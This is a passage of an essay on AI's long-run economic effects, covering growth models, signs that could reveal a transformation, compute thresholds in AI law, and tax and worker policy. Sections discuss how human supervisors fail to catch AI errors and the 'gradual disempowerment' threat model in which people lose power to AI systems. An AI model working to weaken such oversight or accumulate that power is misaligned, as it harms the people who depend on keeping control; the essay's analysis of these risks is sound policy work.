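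Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. METR's findings make that view harder to defend, although Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

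Even full self-improvement would affect some limits much more than others. An AI system that designed a cheap and skilful robot electrician could end a long delay in automating building work. But if the law still required a licensed person to inspect every circuit, the number of inspectors would limit how much the robots could do until lawmakers changed that rule.

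## How soon data could show which endpoint is coming

Unless growth becomes spectacular first, economic data probably won't reveal AI's endpoint before the 2040s, and may not reveal it this century. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI follows past patterns, the growth paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years" whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. The permanent human share affects growth only once automation nearly reaches that limit.

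Their January draft contained the same finding, although it used a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3 and assumed that machines improve faster. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the finding follows largely from the model's design. The outcomes differ only in how good machines ever become at the last few per cent of tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 81% of tasks in 2023. If they keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, they will need almost eighty years to reach 95%. Until then, economic data will reveal almost nothing about whether machines will ever do the last few tasks.

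Faster progress in the near term wouldn't settle the question either. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which AI makes research 25% more productive, in addition to the automation already modeled. After twenty years, output per person was 22% above its earlier trend, compared with 4% without that boost. Economists would see much faster growth in the 2030s, but they still couldn't tell from it whether machines would eventually do everything.

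If every industry improves as fast as computing has, the two outcomes separate sooner, within about four decades of the simulation's start in 2020. But this version starts with growth of 4.2%, and American growth has stayed nearer 2%. That is already evidence against this version as a description of the 2020s, but not against a similar acceleration that starts later.

Some economists expect a much earlier answer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. If something like this happened, the transformation would be obvious without subtle statistics. The absence of such growth might only mean that AI hadn't yet fully automated software research.

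### Two curves with different ceilings

Early data would be hard to interpret even without a model of tasks. Suppose that AI's addition to output follows an S-shaped curve:

*K*/(1 + e<sup>−0.2(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *K* is the ceiling, *t* is the year and *m* is the midpoint, when AI has added half of what it ever will. The two curves below are hypothetical. One has a ceiling of 10% and a midpoint of 2040, and the other a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint halfway through 2051.

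| Added output | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling of 10% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| Ceiling of 100% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 42.6% | 97.6% |

Long before its midpoint *m*, each curve with ceiling *K* is roughly *K* × e<sup>0.2(*t* − *m*)</sup>. Raising the ceiling tenfold and delaying the midpoint by ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 years, therefore leaves the early years almost unchanged. Early data can show how fast AI's effect is growing, but not whether it will level off soon at a low ceiling or later at a high one.

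Between 2030 and 2035, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth on the lower curve and 0.4 on the higher one. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, so nobody could detect that difference. Between 2040 and 2045, the contributions are 0.4 and 2.2 points, a difference that would be easy to detect. Faster or slower curves would change these dates.

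Growth on the lower curve starts to slow after 2040, but even a clear slowdown wouldn't prove that AI had reached its ceiling. American productivity growth also slowed after the information technology boom, before AI arrived.

Strong growth would be much more informative than weak growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, but fifteen years of growth at 4% to 5% would leave output 34% to 54% higher than growth at 2% would. Arnon's formula gives a gain of only about 21%, even if AI does all the work exposed to it for free. So if AI caused the extra growth, by about 2040 Moll and Imas's baseline would rule out most estimates of modest change, while growth at 2.3% over the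 same fifteen years would rule out very little.

### Adoption, profits and software releases

The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). This is evidence that adoption hasn't stalled. But the two figures fit a curve that levels off at half of all firms just as well as one that reaches every firm. They also don't show how much each firm gains, since a company that uses AI to write a newsletter counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

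Profits are closer to an economic effect but also hard to interpret. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

Profits may stay flat at companies that use AI agents because the agents achieve little, because the companies are still paying to install them, or because competition forces the companies to pass the gains to customers through lower prices. Higher profits wouldn't prove that the whole economy had gained much, because one company's extra profit can come from its rivals.

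Software provides more direct evidence of weak links. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

In the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, coding that is 2.8 times as productive raises releases by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the cost of a release. Making coding free would then raise releases by at most 56%. This calculation is rough because it uses the largest increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, 180%, and assumes that everything else stays the same. If AI learns to test, review and design software as well as it codes, releases could rise much further. The gap between coding and releases is therefore good evidence that other work limits software today,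 but weak evidence that it still will in 2045.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics measure the effect that matters most for the endpoint, but they can mislead during a long reorganisation. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm moves eight of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 92. Measured productivity falls by 8%, because the statistics include the eight workers' time but not the value of the new methods they are developing. When the redesign is finished, the eight return to production and the 100 workers make 110 units a year. Measured productivity then rises by almost 20%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

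In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern for the way measured productivity dips and then rises. The pattern is a good reason not to treat disappointing productivity figures as proof that AI is useless, but it doesn't show that large gains are coming. If the redesign had raised output to only 101 units, the first year would have looked the same, because the dip depends on how much the firm invests, not on how well the investment turns out.

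The J-curve can still help to distinguish the endpoints later, because it can explain weak productivity only for a limited time. Once firms stop increasing their spending on reorganisation, the hidden investment should begin to raise productivity. If most large firms had finished reorganising by 2045 and productivity growth was still ordinary, a big delayed gain from today's uses of AI would be much less likely. Better data on what firms spend on training, redesign and custom software would make this easier to judge.

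### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid predicting the endpoint, but they have made two predictions about what AI will be able to do. They say that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

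Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology. They think forecasting differs from chess, where a computer gains a decisive advantage by calculating far more than a person can. They argue that trained forecasting teams with simple tools can already get almost everything useful out of the available information, and that nobody can remove the remaining error without better data, such as better polls.

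In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, ahead of most of the people who entered. This was impressive, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because some people still did better and most entrants were competing alone instead of in trained teams. The result is also old by the standards of AI, so it is weak evidence of how the best current systems would do.

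A fair test would give an AI system and a trained team the same geopolitical questions and deadlines, and would set in advance how large a lead counts as "meaningful". It would also need a rule about which tools the team may use, since AI can improve human teams too, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. A team using the best AI system available could match it just by copying its answers, so the prediction could hardly fail. Their phrase "simple automated tools" suggests a fairer comparison with a team that has spreadsheets and basic statistical models.

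AI has come closer to refuting the prediction about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Clearly, both groups are trained humans and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful.

But donating to charity isn't necessarily against donors' interests, since many want to help and are glad afterwards that they did. A stricter test would measure whether AI can get people to make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards, such as buying a product they later regret. Researchers can't ethically let participants suffer serious losses, so they would have to use small stakes, which may not show what happens when the stakes are high. Hackenburg and colleagues' result makes the prediction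 less plausible but doesn't refute it.

Even if both predictions failed, the endpoint would remain uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to expect people to keep a large role in judging and deciding. But political forecasting is a tiny part of the economy, and much commercial persuasion only moves customers from one company to another, so an AI system could be better than anyone at both without adding much to GDP.

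### Forecasts that reach 2050

Expert forecasts that reach as far as 2050 are mostly about what AI will be able to do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's date is 2050, and the median date among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, is 2047.

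Multiplying the experts' 80% by the even chance that it arrives by 2050 gives a probability of roughly 40% by that year. The forecasts may be too cautious, because the institute says elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

An earlier date for AGI would make a transformation more likely, but it wouldn't settle how large AI's effect will be. The definition covers roughly the cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's model, where making that work free raises output by only 19% if nothing else changes. The gain would be far larger if AI then solved robotics or made research much faster.

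Forecasts of the economic effect are vaguer. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) thinks the next 25 to 30 years will probably fall between greatly accelerated growth and "business as usual", which he compares to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He says growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but he doesn't say when. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company approached him after he had finished the article.

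These forecasts are too uncertain for a government to rely on when choosing which endpoint to plan for. They can also change a lot before any new economic data arrive. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the income gain by 2060 changed between January and March, and Jones changed it again in May, to 15%.

### Better signs of the endpoint

The share of national income that goes to AI would be one useful sign. Computers' share fell after the dot-com boom because they got cheaper faster than people found new tasks for them, according to Future Economist, a blog that covered one of Jones's lectures. If AI's share also peaks and then falls while AI keeps getting cheaper, the rest of the economy is probably limiting its effects. If the share keeps rising for decades despite falling prices, AI is probably taking on new work quickly or replacing other inputs more easily than computers did. Spending on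 data centres is a poor substitute for this measure because it reflects the income investors expect from AI.

In the long run, the capital share distinguishes Jones and Tonetti's outcomes more sharply than any other measure, because it ends at zero if some work stays human and at 100% if none does. But the difference appears very late. In a rough calculation from their equations, the capital share under the two outcomes differs by only three or four percentage points even when machines do 95% of tasks. By their figures, the actual share rose by nine points between 2000 and 2023, mostly before recent AI could have had much effect. A change of a few points in either direction would therefore mean little, but a long rise to 60% or 70% would be strong evidence that human work was losing its importance.

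Wages in work that resists automation might give an earlier sign. If AI makes most other things cheap, Baumol's cost disease should shift spending towards human carers, teachers and electricians and raise their wages quickly. If AI has only modest effects, those wages should rise at roughly their usual pace. But workers who lose office jobs may move into care and the trades, which would hold wages down even if AI were changing the economy enormously. Tracking employment and household spending in these jobs, as well as wages, would therefore help.

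Rising wages also don't show that people will keep doing the work. Handloom weavers' wages rose before machines replaced them. Fast-rising pay even gives companies a stronger reason to automate a job, so a boom in electricians' wages could be a sign that their work is a weak link now and that companies will later try to use robots for it.

The most direct approach is to track tasks that have not yet been automated. Researchers could choose 100 tasks that only people did in 2023, define what would count as automating each one, and check the list every year. If automation continued at the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the whole economy, about 19 of the tasks would be automated by 2035. At the computer industry's rate, about 40 would be. That difference would be much easier to see than a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, especially if researchers chose the tasks before they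 knew which ones AI could do easily.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring old houses, and these could soon test their view. In Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. If robots are rewiring old houses cheaply in 2032, Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation will look much too cautious. If the best robots still can't do it in 2040, McCluskey will have been wrong about timing, though machines might still learn the work later.

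A list like this should give separate dates for when AI can first do a task and when firms routinely use it for that task. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for the first date. They think AI must reach such capability thresholds to have a large effect, but that reaching them is not always enough. If AI could do a task cheaply and reliably for fifteen years and firms still paid people to do it, the researchers could ask whether a law, customers' preferences or something else was responsible. A preference that was just as strong after fifteen years would be much better evidence of a permanent limit than slow adoption in the first two or three.

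## Priorities for the 2030s and 2040s if transformation comes slowly

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI in the 2030s, before economic data can show whether a transformation is on its way or the change will stay modest. If a transformation is coming late, the 2030s will probably look fairly ordinary, and the biggest changes to incomes and power will come afterwards. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) offers a staged plan, but its stages depend on how far AI has replaced human labour and have no dates. The timing used here, with regulation and supervision in the 2030s and taxation and ownership in the 2040s, is therefore inferred from how long each takes to set up and when people would need it.

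### What an extra decade can buy

Slow adoption gives people time to test AI systems repeatedly in real use. To show with 95% confidence that a medical AI system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases with no serious mistakes. This would take ten years at a hospital with 3,000 suitable patients a year, but four months if thirty such hospitals shared their results.

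Sharing data matters because developers keep changing their models. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a hospital working alone will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. An extra decade will therefore produce good evidence only if hospitals pool their data and a regulator decides which updates need a new test.

Extra time also lets governments train regulators, since somebody who audits medical AI needs to understand both medicine and machine learning. But slow economic change gives no extra time to prepare for misuse, so resilience against attacks can't wait for the transformation. Jones adds that weak links may even speed up the harm, because one broken link can stop a whole chain. An attacker who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage while AI was still adding little to output.

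### Sixty-two years to four inspectors

British factory law shows how much time a country can waste during a slow transformation. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament first limited factory hours in 1802, but only for apprentices, and it left enforcement to unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates. In 1819 it banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day, again without professional inspectors. It created paid inspectors in 1833, 62 years after Cromford opened, and appointed four to cover thousands of textile mills. Women and teenagers in those mills got a ten-hour day in 1847, but workers in many other industries did not get similar protection until 1867.

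The inspectors also lacked basic records. The 1833 Act limited children under thirteen to nine hours a day, but civil registration of births in England and Wales began only in 1837. Inspectors had to rely on surgeons who guessed a child's age from her appearance, so an employer could pass off a tall ten-year-old as thirteen. People inspecting AI could have a similar problem if nobody has recorded which hospitals and courts use which systems, or what went wrong when those systems failed. Setting up those records in the early 2030s would cost far less than reconstructing them later.

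Parliament had been legislating about factory children since 1802, so little of the delay was due to ignorance. Many mill owners opposed shorter hours, and the economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that their entire net profit came from the last hour of the working day. A slow transformation gives reformers time to organise, but businesses that profit from the existing rules can use that time to defend them.

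### Why a fixed compute threshold wears out

Governments that act early, however, may find that their rules no longer fit the technology. Several AI laws require extra scrutiny for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

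Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. If that continued, the computation needed for a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fall like this:

| Years from now | Reduction | Operations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
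| 5 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 10 | About 59,000 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The computation needed to reproduce the capability would fall below the European threshold in just over two years. After ten years, it would be less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and one of today's high-end AI chips could do the training in about seven weeks.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether efficiency can improve that fast for a decade or whether every capability would benefit equally. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the requirement would fall about a thousandfold in ten years.

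A fixed threshold would still cover the largest new models, which is useful because the newest dangers may appear there first. But it would no longer cover every model with the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it. Lowering it each year to keep covering those models would eventually bring in universities, small companies and hobbyists, and make nonproliferation very hard to enforce.

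Lawmakers can plan for this. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. A more durable law would name the capabilities it covers, use computation only to decide which models to test first, and require a regulator to revise the computation threshold on a fixed schedule. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and such a law would depend on regulators having good tests of capability, which are harder to design than a count of operations.

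### Whether supervisors will notice mistakes

Rules that require human supervision could also become less effective over time, even if their wording stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become AI control, but that control protects people only if supervisors can spot what goes wrong. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that when a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check all of its work, because they don't know where the mistakes are.

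People are bad at this kind of checking. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They did far better when monitoring was their only task. Psychologists call this kind of poor monitoring "automation complacency", and later research found it among experts as well as novices.

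Mistakes also become harder to find as they become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 16% of the tools when one image in ten contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If people missed errors in AI-written documents at the same rates, a more reliable system could still let more errors through:

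| | Error in 1 of 10 documents | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 100, ten times the documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Share people miss | 16% | 30% | 30% |
| Undetected errors | 16 | 3 | 30 |

The AI in the last column is ten times as reliable as the one in the first, but nearly twice as many errors go undetected because people use it much more. The exact figures are only illustrative, since reading a contract is different from looking for a hammer in a suitcase.

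Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified the mammograms correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) also cites evidence that people are poor at judging the accuracy of a language model they use as a search engine, and often overconfident about it.

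All these experiments used tasks whose right answers the researchers knew. Supervision gets much harder if AI produces a bridge design or a legal strategy that its supervisor couldn't have produced and doesn't fully understand. She might then approve a bridge design because the system's earlier designs worked, but that is little evidence that the new one is sound.

The supply of good supervisors could also shrink. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that employers who cut junior jobs threaten the way people become experts. There are early signs of such cuts. Tawil cites a Stanford finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in an August 2026 update. Researchers still dispute how much of this AI caused. But if it takes ten years to train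 a good structural engineer, a firm that stops hiring graduates in 2028 will notice the shortage in 2038, when it most needs people who can question an AI's designs.

Airports partly address this problem with screening software that sometimes inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Hospitals, banks and government offices could plant known errors in AI work, publish how many their supervisors catch, and cut each person's workload when the rate falls too low. Some work would also need a slow, complete review by people who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

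These measures are inferences from the research, and they would cost money. If a supervisor spends half her time on full reviews, she can oversee much less work, so AI will add less to output. Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, but they are still much better evidence than a signature on a form, which is all that a rule requiring human approval guarantees.

### Gradual disempowerment

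Even supervisors who catch every technical mistake may have no say in what the systems are for. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power.

They first observe that large institutions serve people reasonably well today, but not automatically. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need people. A company has to treat its engineers well enough to keep them. A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs the soldiers to obey.

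Companies and governments need people a little less each time AI replaces one. Each replacement matters little and may be sensible, since it gives a company cheaper engineering or a government faster offices. But as replacements add up, a government that earns most of its revenue from a few data-centre owners has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. People also lose influence as consumers and voters, because those without wages have less to spend, and voters find it harder to direct a state when AI systems draft its laws and budgets.

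Kulveit and colleagues add that some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as products designed to be addictive, and AI could follow those incentives more effectively than people do. The losses also reinforce each other. Richer AI companies can win more favourable laws, which make them richer still, while AI-written news and entertainment may persuade people that these changes are normal. In the worst case, people can no longer get enough resources to stay alive.

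The argument fits delayed transformation well because it assumes that AI will replace most human work, but not that this will happen fast. It would be much weaker if people still did a large part of essential work, because firms and states would still depend on them.

States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence of how governments treat citizens whose taxes they don't need. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares an automated economy with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most people in those countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on public jobs and services. Their citizens are far from destitute but have little power over their rulers, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear in the early stages.

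Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and depends on their labour, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither taxes nor labour from its people.

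### Who would lose power, and whether people would resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes the strongest case against the paper. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money will also still decide what culture is worth producing. On this view, a few people could end up with nearly all the power, but it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose theirs too, unless the AI systems were working against them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the chance of everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

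This is convincing about the people at the top but, as the notes acknowledge, offers little comfort to anyone else, because most people own very little capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the Gini coefficient for US ownership of publicly traded shares exceeds 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more unequal. For someone without shares, it makes little practical difference whether power has passed to machines or to a few hundred people who own them.

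Ownership may not protect every owner either. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Crafts's figures fit this, since land rents shrank as a share of national income. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and many stayed rich. Their example is better evidence that owning the wrong assets is risky than that owners as a group will lose control.

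Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, and thinks their expectations about AI could cause abrupt social change before the technology does. The cancelled data-centre projects of early 2026 are a small example of such resistance.

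The same notes suggest that society can deal with problems as they appear, since people would have time to understand a gradual change and AI to help them. The Factory Acts are mixed evidence. Reformers won a ten-hour day for women and teenagers when most factory workers couldn't vote. But this took 76 years from Cromford, and throughout that time the mills could not run without workers. Strikes and riots cost employers money and frightened governments. If AI could do the work, strikes would put much less pressure on employers, so a response that took as long might come too late.

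The change could also be hard to notice because people would still be involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people hold every position. Governments that waited for fully automated companies before reacting would miss this stage.

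It would make sense for governments to begin measuring human influence in the 2030s. They could track how much of their revenue comes from wages, how often officials overrule AI recommendations, and how many people own a meaningful amount of capital. They can also change how many people own capital.

### Taxes when wages are a smaller share of income

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. If governments tax wages at an average of 30% and take 10% of income from capital, their revenue depends on how national income is divided:

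| Workers' share of income | From wages | From capital | Total revenue, as a share of national income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 19.5% | 3.5% | 23% |
| 50% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 30% | 9% | 7% | 16% |

To raise as much from wages in the last row as in the first, the government would have to tax them at 65%.

A smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money. If AI doubled output, 16% of the new total would be worth more than 23% of the old one. But more people might then need support, and Baumol's cost disease could make public services more expensive by raising the pay of teachers and nurses.

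A delayed transformation won't necessarily shrink the wage share. In Jones and Tonetti's model, nearly all income eventually goes to workers if some tasks stay human permanently. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise for a while and then fall back if AI can automate only some essential tasks. In their model, capital's share of income approaches 100% only when AI can do all of them. Governments in the 2040s may not know whether AI will eventually do every essential task, so they need taxes that work either way.

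That is an advantage of Korinek and Lockwood's main proposal to rely more on taxing consumption as labour loses importance. A retired investor pays no tax on wages, but she pays VAT whenever she spends her dividends. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to taxing wages together with the wealth people already have, and it doesn't discourage them from saving. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI tokens, the units of text a model processes, only when they are sold to final customers. A family would pay the tax when it used a chatbot, but a bakery using AI to plan its deliveries would not, because its customers already pay tax on the bread.

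Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems controlled much of the economy and reinvested their earnings, because nobody would be consuming those earnings. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. The slower simulations produce nothing close to this situation by the 2040s.

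Growiec and colleagues prefer to tax or share capital much earlier. They argue that software is easy to copy, so once AI can do all essential work, the scarce input will be the chips and robots it runs on, and income will go to their owners. A token tax could reduce inequality at first, but would eventually raise almost nothing because AI software's share of income would fall towards zero.

The two proposals differ partly because they answer different questions. Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise money with the least damage to the economy, and taxing the ordinary return on capital discourages people from building more of it. Growiec and colleagues ask what would reduce inequality, and deliberately leave out most of the ways people would change their behaviour, so their framework makes capital taxes look easier than they would be. They warn, however, that owners may move capital abroad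 and that effective taxes may need international agreement. A country that owns few chips or AI companies would have a harder task, since much of the income would go abroad before the country could redistribute it.

### Shares in the machines

Governments could avoid some of these problems by owning capital instead of taxing it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest starting with public wealth funds that invest in AI, and with universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. Such stakes work as insurance because they pay more if AI makes capital more valuable, which is when wages may be falling.

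Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership will become concentrated again. When Russia privatised state companies in the early 1990s, for example, the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, and many poor people sold them cheaply. Alaska avoids this by keeping its oil money in a public fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Residents can't sell their claim on the fund.

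Building a large fund takes time. A government that bought 0.5% of its country's capital each year from 2030 would own 10% by 2050. If that capital was worth five times national income, the purchases would cost about 2.5% of national income a year, which is more than many rich countries spend on defence. If capital's share of income stayed at today's level, the 10% stake would earn about 3.5% of national income before depreciation, and twice that if capital's share doubled. A government that waited until wages had fallen would have to buy the same assets at higher prices with less tax revenue.

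*Position* calls for token taxes before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens who no longer pay for the state. That incentive is hard to measure, but governments have often been late even when they had it. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025), which comments on an earlier draft of their paper, notes that the welfare state, modern income tax and VAT each followed a major shift in the economy, "sometimes belatedly".

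Workers have the most bargaining power while employers still need them, but some ways of using it can make them lose it sooner. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators gave building owners a reason to replace them. A union that bargains in the 2030s only to keep certain tasks human may face the same response. A union that also wins its members shares in the company, or supports a national fund, will leave them with an income if machines later take over their work.

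## Priorities for the 2030s and 2040s if effects stay modest

If AI's effects stay modest, most workers won't need to own shares in the machines for protection, but people in a few occupations could still lose their livelihoods. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list massive job losses in specific occupations among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. Their policy advice has no dates, so the division by decade here is an inference: support for workers, regulation, adoption and financial risk come first, in the 2030s, and outdated systems and powers become the bigger problem in the 2040s.

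### An occupation that shrinks by half

Narayanan compares AI with the internet, whose effect on productivity he considers small, but he still includes "some professions decimated" in the comparison. Customer service could be next, since Tawil reports that even many people who expect slow change think these jobs will decline significantly within fifteen years.

In 2024, about 2.8 million Americans were customer service representatives, with median pay of about $43,000 a year. If half of those jobs disappeared over fifteen years, the total loss would be less than 1% of American employment. It would average about 8,000 jobs a month, which ordinary changes in the national figures would easily hide.

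Many of these jobs could go without layoffs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 340,000 openings a year in customer service, mostly to replace people who leave, so employers could cut 93,000 jobs a year by leaving some of those openings unfilled. But a company that closes a call centre may dismiss 800 people in one town on the same day. Support would have to start when a large local employer closes, because a programme triggered by a rise in national unemployment might never start.

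It should also focus on people who already do the work. Tawil mentions telephone operators, whose jobs AT&T automated between 1920 and 1940. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who entered the workforce afterwards got other jobs, but that ten years later, existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working.

Retraining has a weak record. According to Tawil, the benefits of one important American programme faded partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical courses tend to raise wages more than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI. He therefore recommends piloting short training courses and wage insurance, which gives displaced workers cash if their new job pays less than their old one.

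An American wage insurance scheme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A customer service representative who moved from a $43,000 job to a $33,000 one would get $5,000 a year. If all 1.4 million lost jobs led to a maximum claim, the total cost would be $14 billion, or less than $1 billion a year. Arnon's projected gain of 1.5% by 2035 would be worth more than $450 billion a year at the current size of the American economy. Even a modest gain could therefore pay for much more generous support, including for people who find no new job and so get nothing from wage insurance.

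Modest change could be harder on displaced workers than a boom. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one person to oversee them. The shop saves some wages, but its customers don't need more food. In a boom, people would have more money to spend on other things, which would create jobs elsewhere.

### Laws that already apply

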